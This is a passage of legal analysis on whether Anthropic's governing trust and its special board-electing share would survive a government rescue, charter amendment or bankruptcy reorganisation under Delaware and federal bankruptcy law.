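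If the government then bought ordinary shares, it would gain little control. Class A stock carries at most 49.9% of the vote, so a government that owned 60% of that stock would have about 30% of the votes and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. New Class A shares would not dilute the Trust's right to four seats either. A rescuer that wanted its own directors would have to ask the Trust to elect them or insist on a new charter.

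Outside bankruptcy, the Trust could resist. The board must approve a change to the charter, and the Trust can fill most of the board's seats. Delaware law also gives each class of shares a separate vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, so the Trust, which holds the only Class T share, could block such an amendment. Under the September charter that loops examined, converting that share into ordinary stock required the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several other classes.

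If the trustees refused, the founders could try to overrule them with the employees' support, and employees whose jobs depended on the government's money would probably back them. A rescuer might also merge the company into a new one without the Trust's consent, if Anthropic's charter lacked wording like that in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998). In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred shareholders vote as a class on a merger that would have erased their rights, because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

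The trustees might also agree to give up their role. If the alternative was a liquidation in which the models went to the highest bidder, they could reasonably decide that a rescue without the Trust served humanity better. Their bargaining position would be strongest before the company ran out of cash, when they could ask for a safety duty in the new charter in return for their consent.

Their position would be much weaker in bankruptcy. A court can approve a reorganisation plan that rewrites the charter, and Delaware law lets the company carry out the plan without another vote by its directors or stockholders. Creditors negotiate the plan using their claims for the money they are owed. The Trust would have no financial claim to bargain with, because the Class T share has no economic rights, though as a shareholder it could ask the court to hear its objections.

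A further difficulty is that the federal Bankruptcy Code requires a reorganised company's charter to prohibit nonvoting shares and to distribute voting power appropriately among the classes that have it. Creditors about to become the new owners could argue that a share with no money at stake should not elect most of the board. The trustees could respond that the Code also requires a plan's method of selecting directors to be consistent with public policy, as well as with the interests of creditors and shareholders. Preventing a dangerous launch is a legitimate public policy goal, but a judge used to protecting creditors might not be persuaded.

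A government lending to the bankrupt company could settle the matter by making its loan conditional on a plan that kept the Trust. It could also ask the trustees to elect a director of its choosing. That director would have the same balancing duty as the other six and could vote openly for a delay that cost shareholders money, but would need three other directors to agree. A serving official would be a poor choice, because section 365 protects only disinterested decisions and the government might have its own reasons to want the model released or held back.
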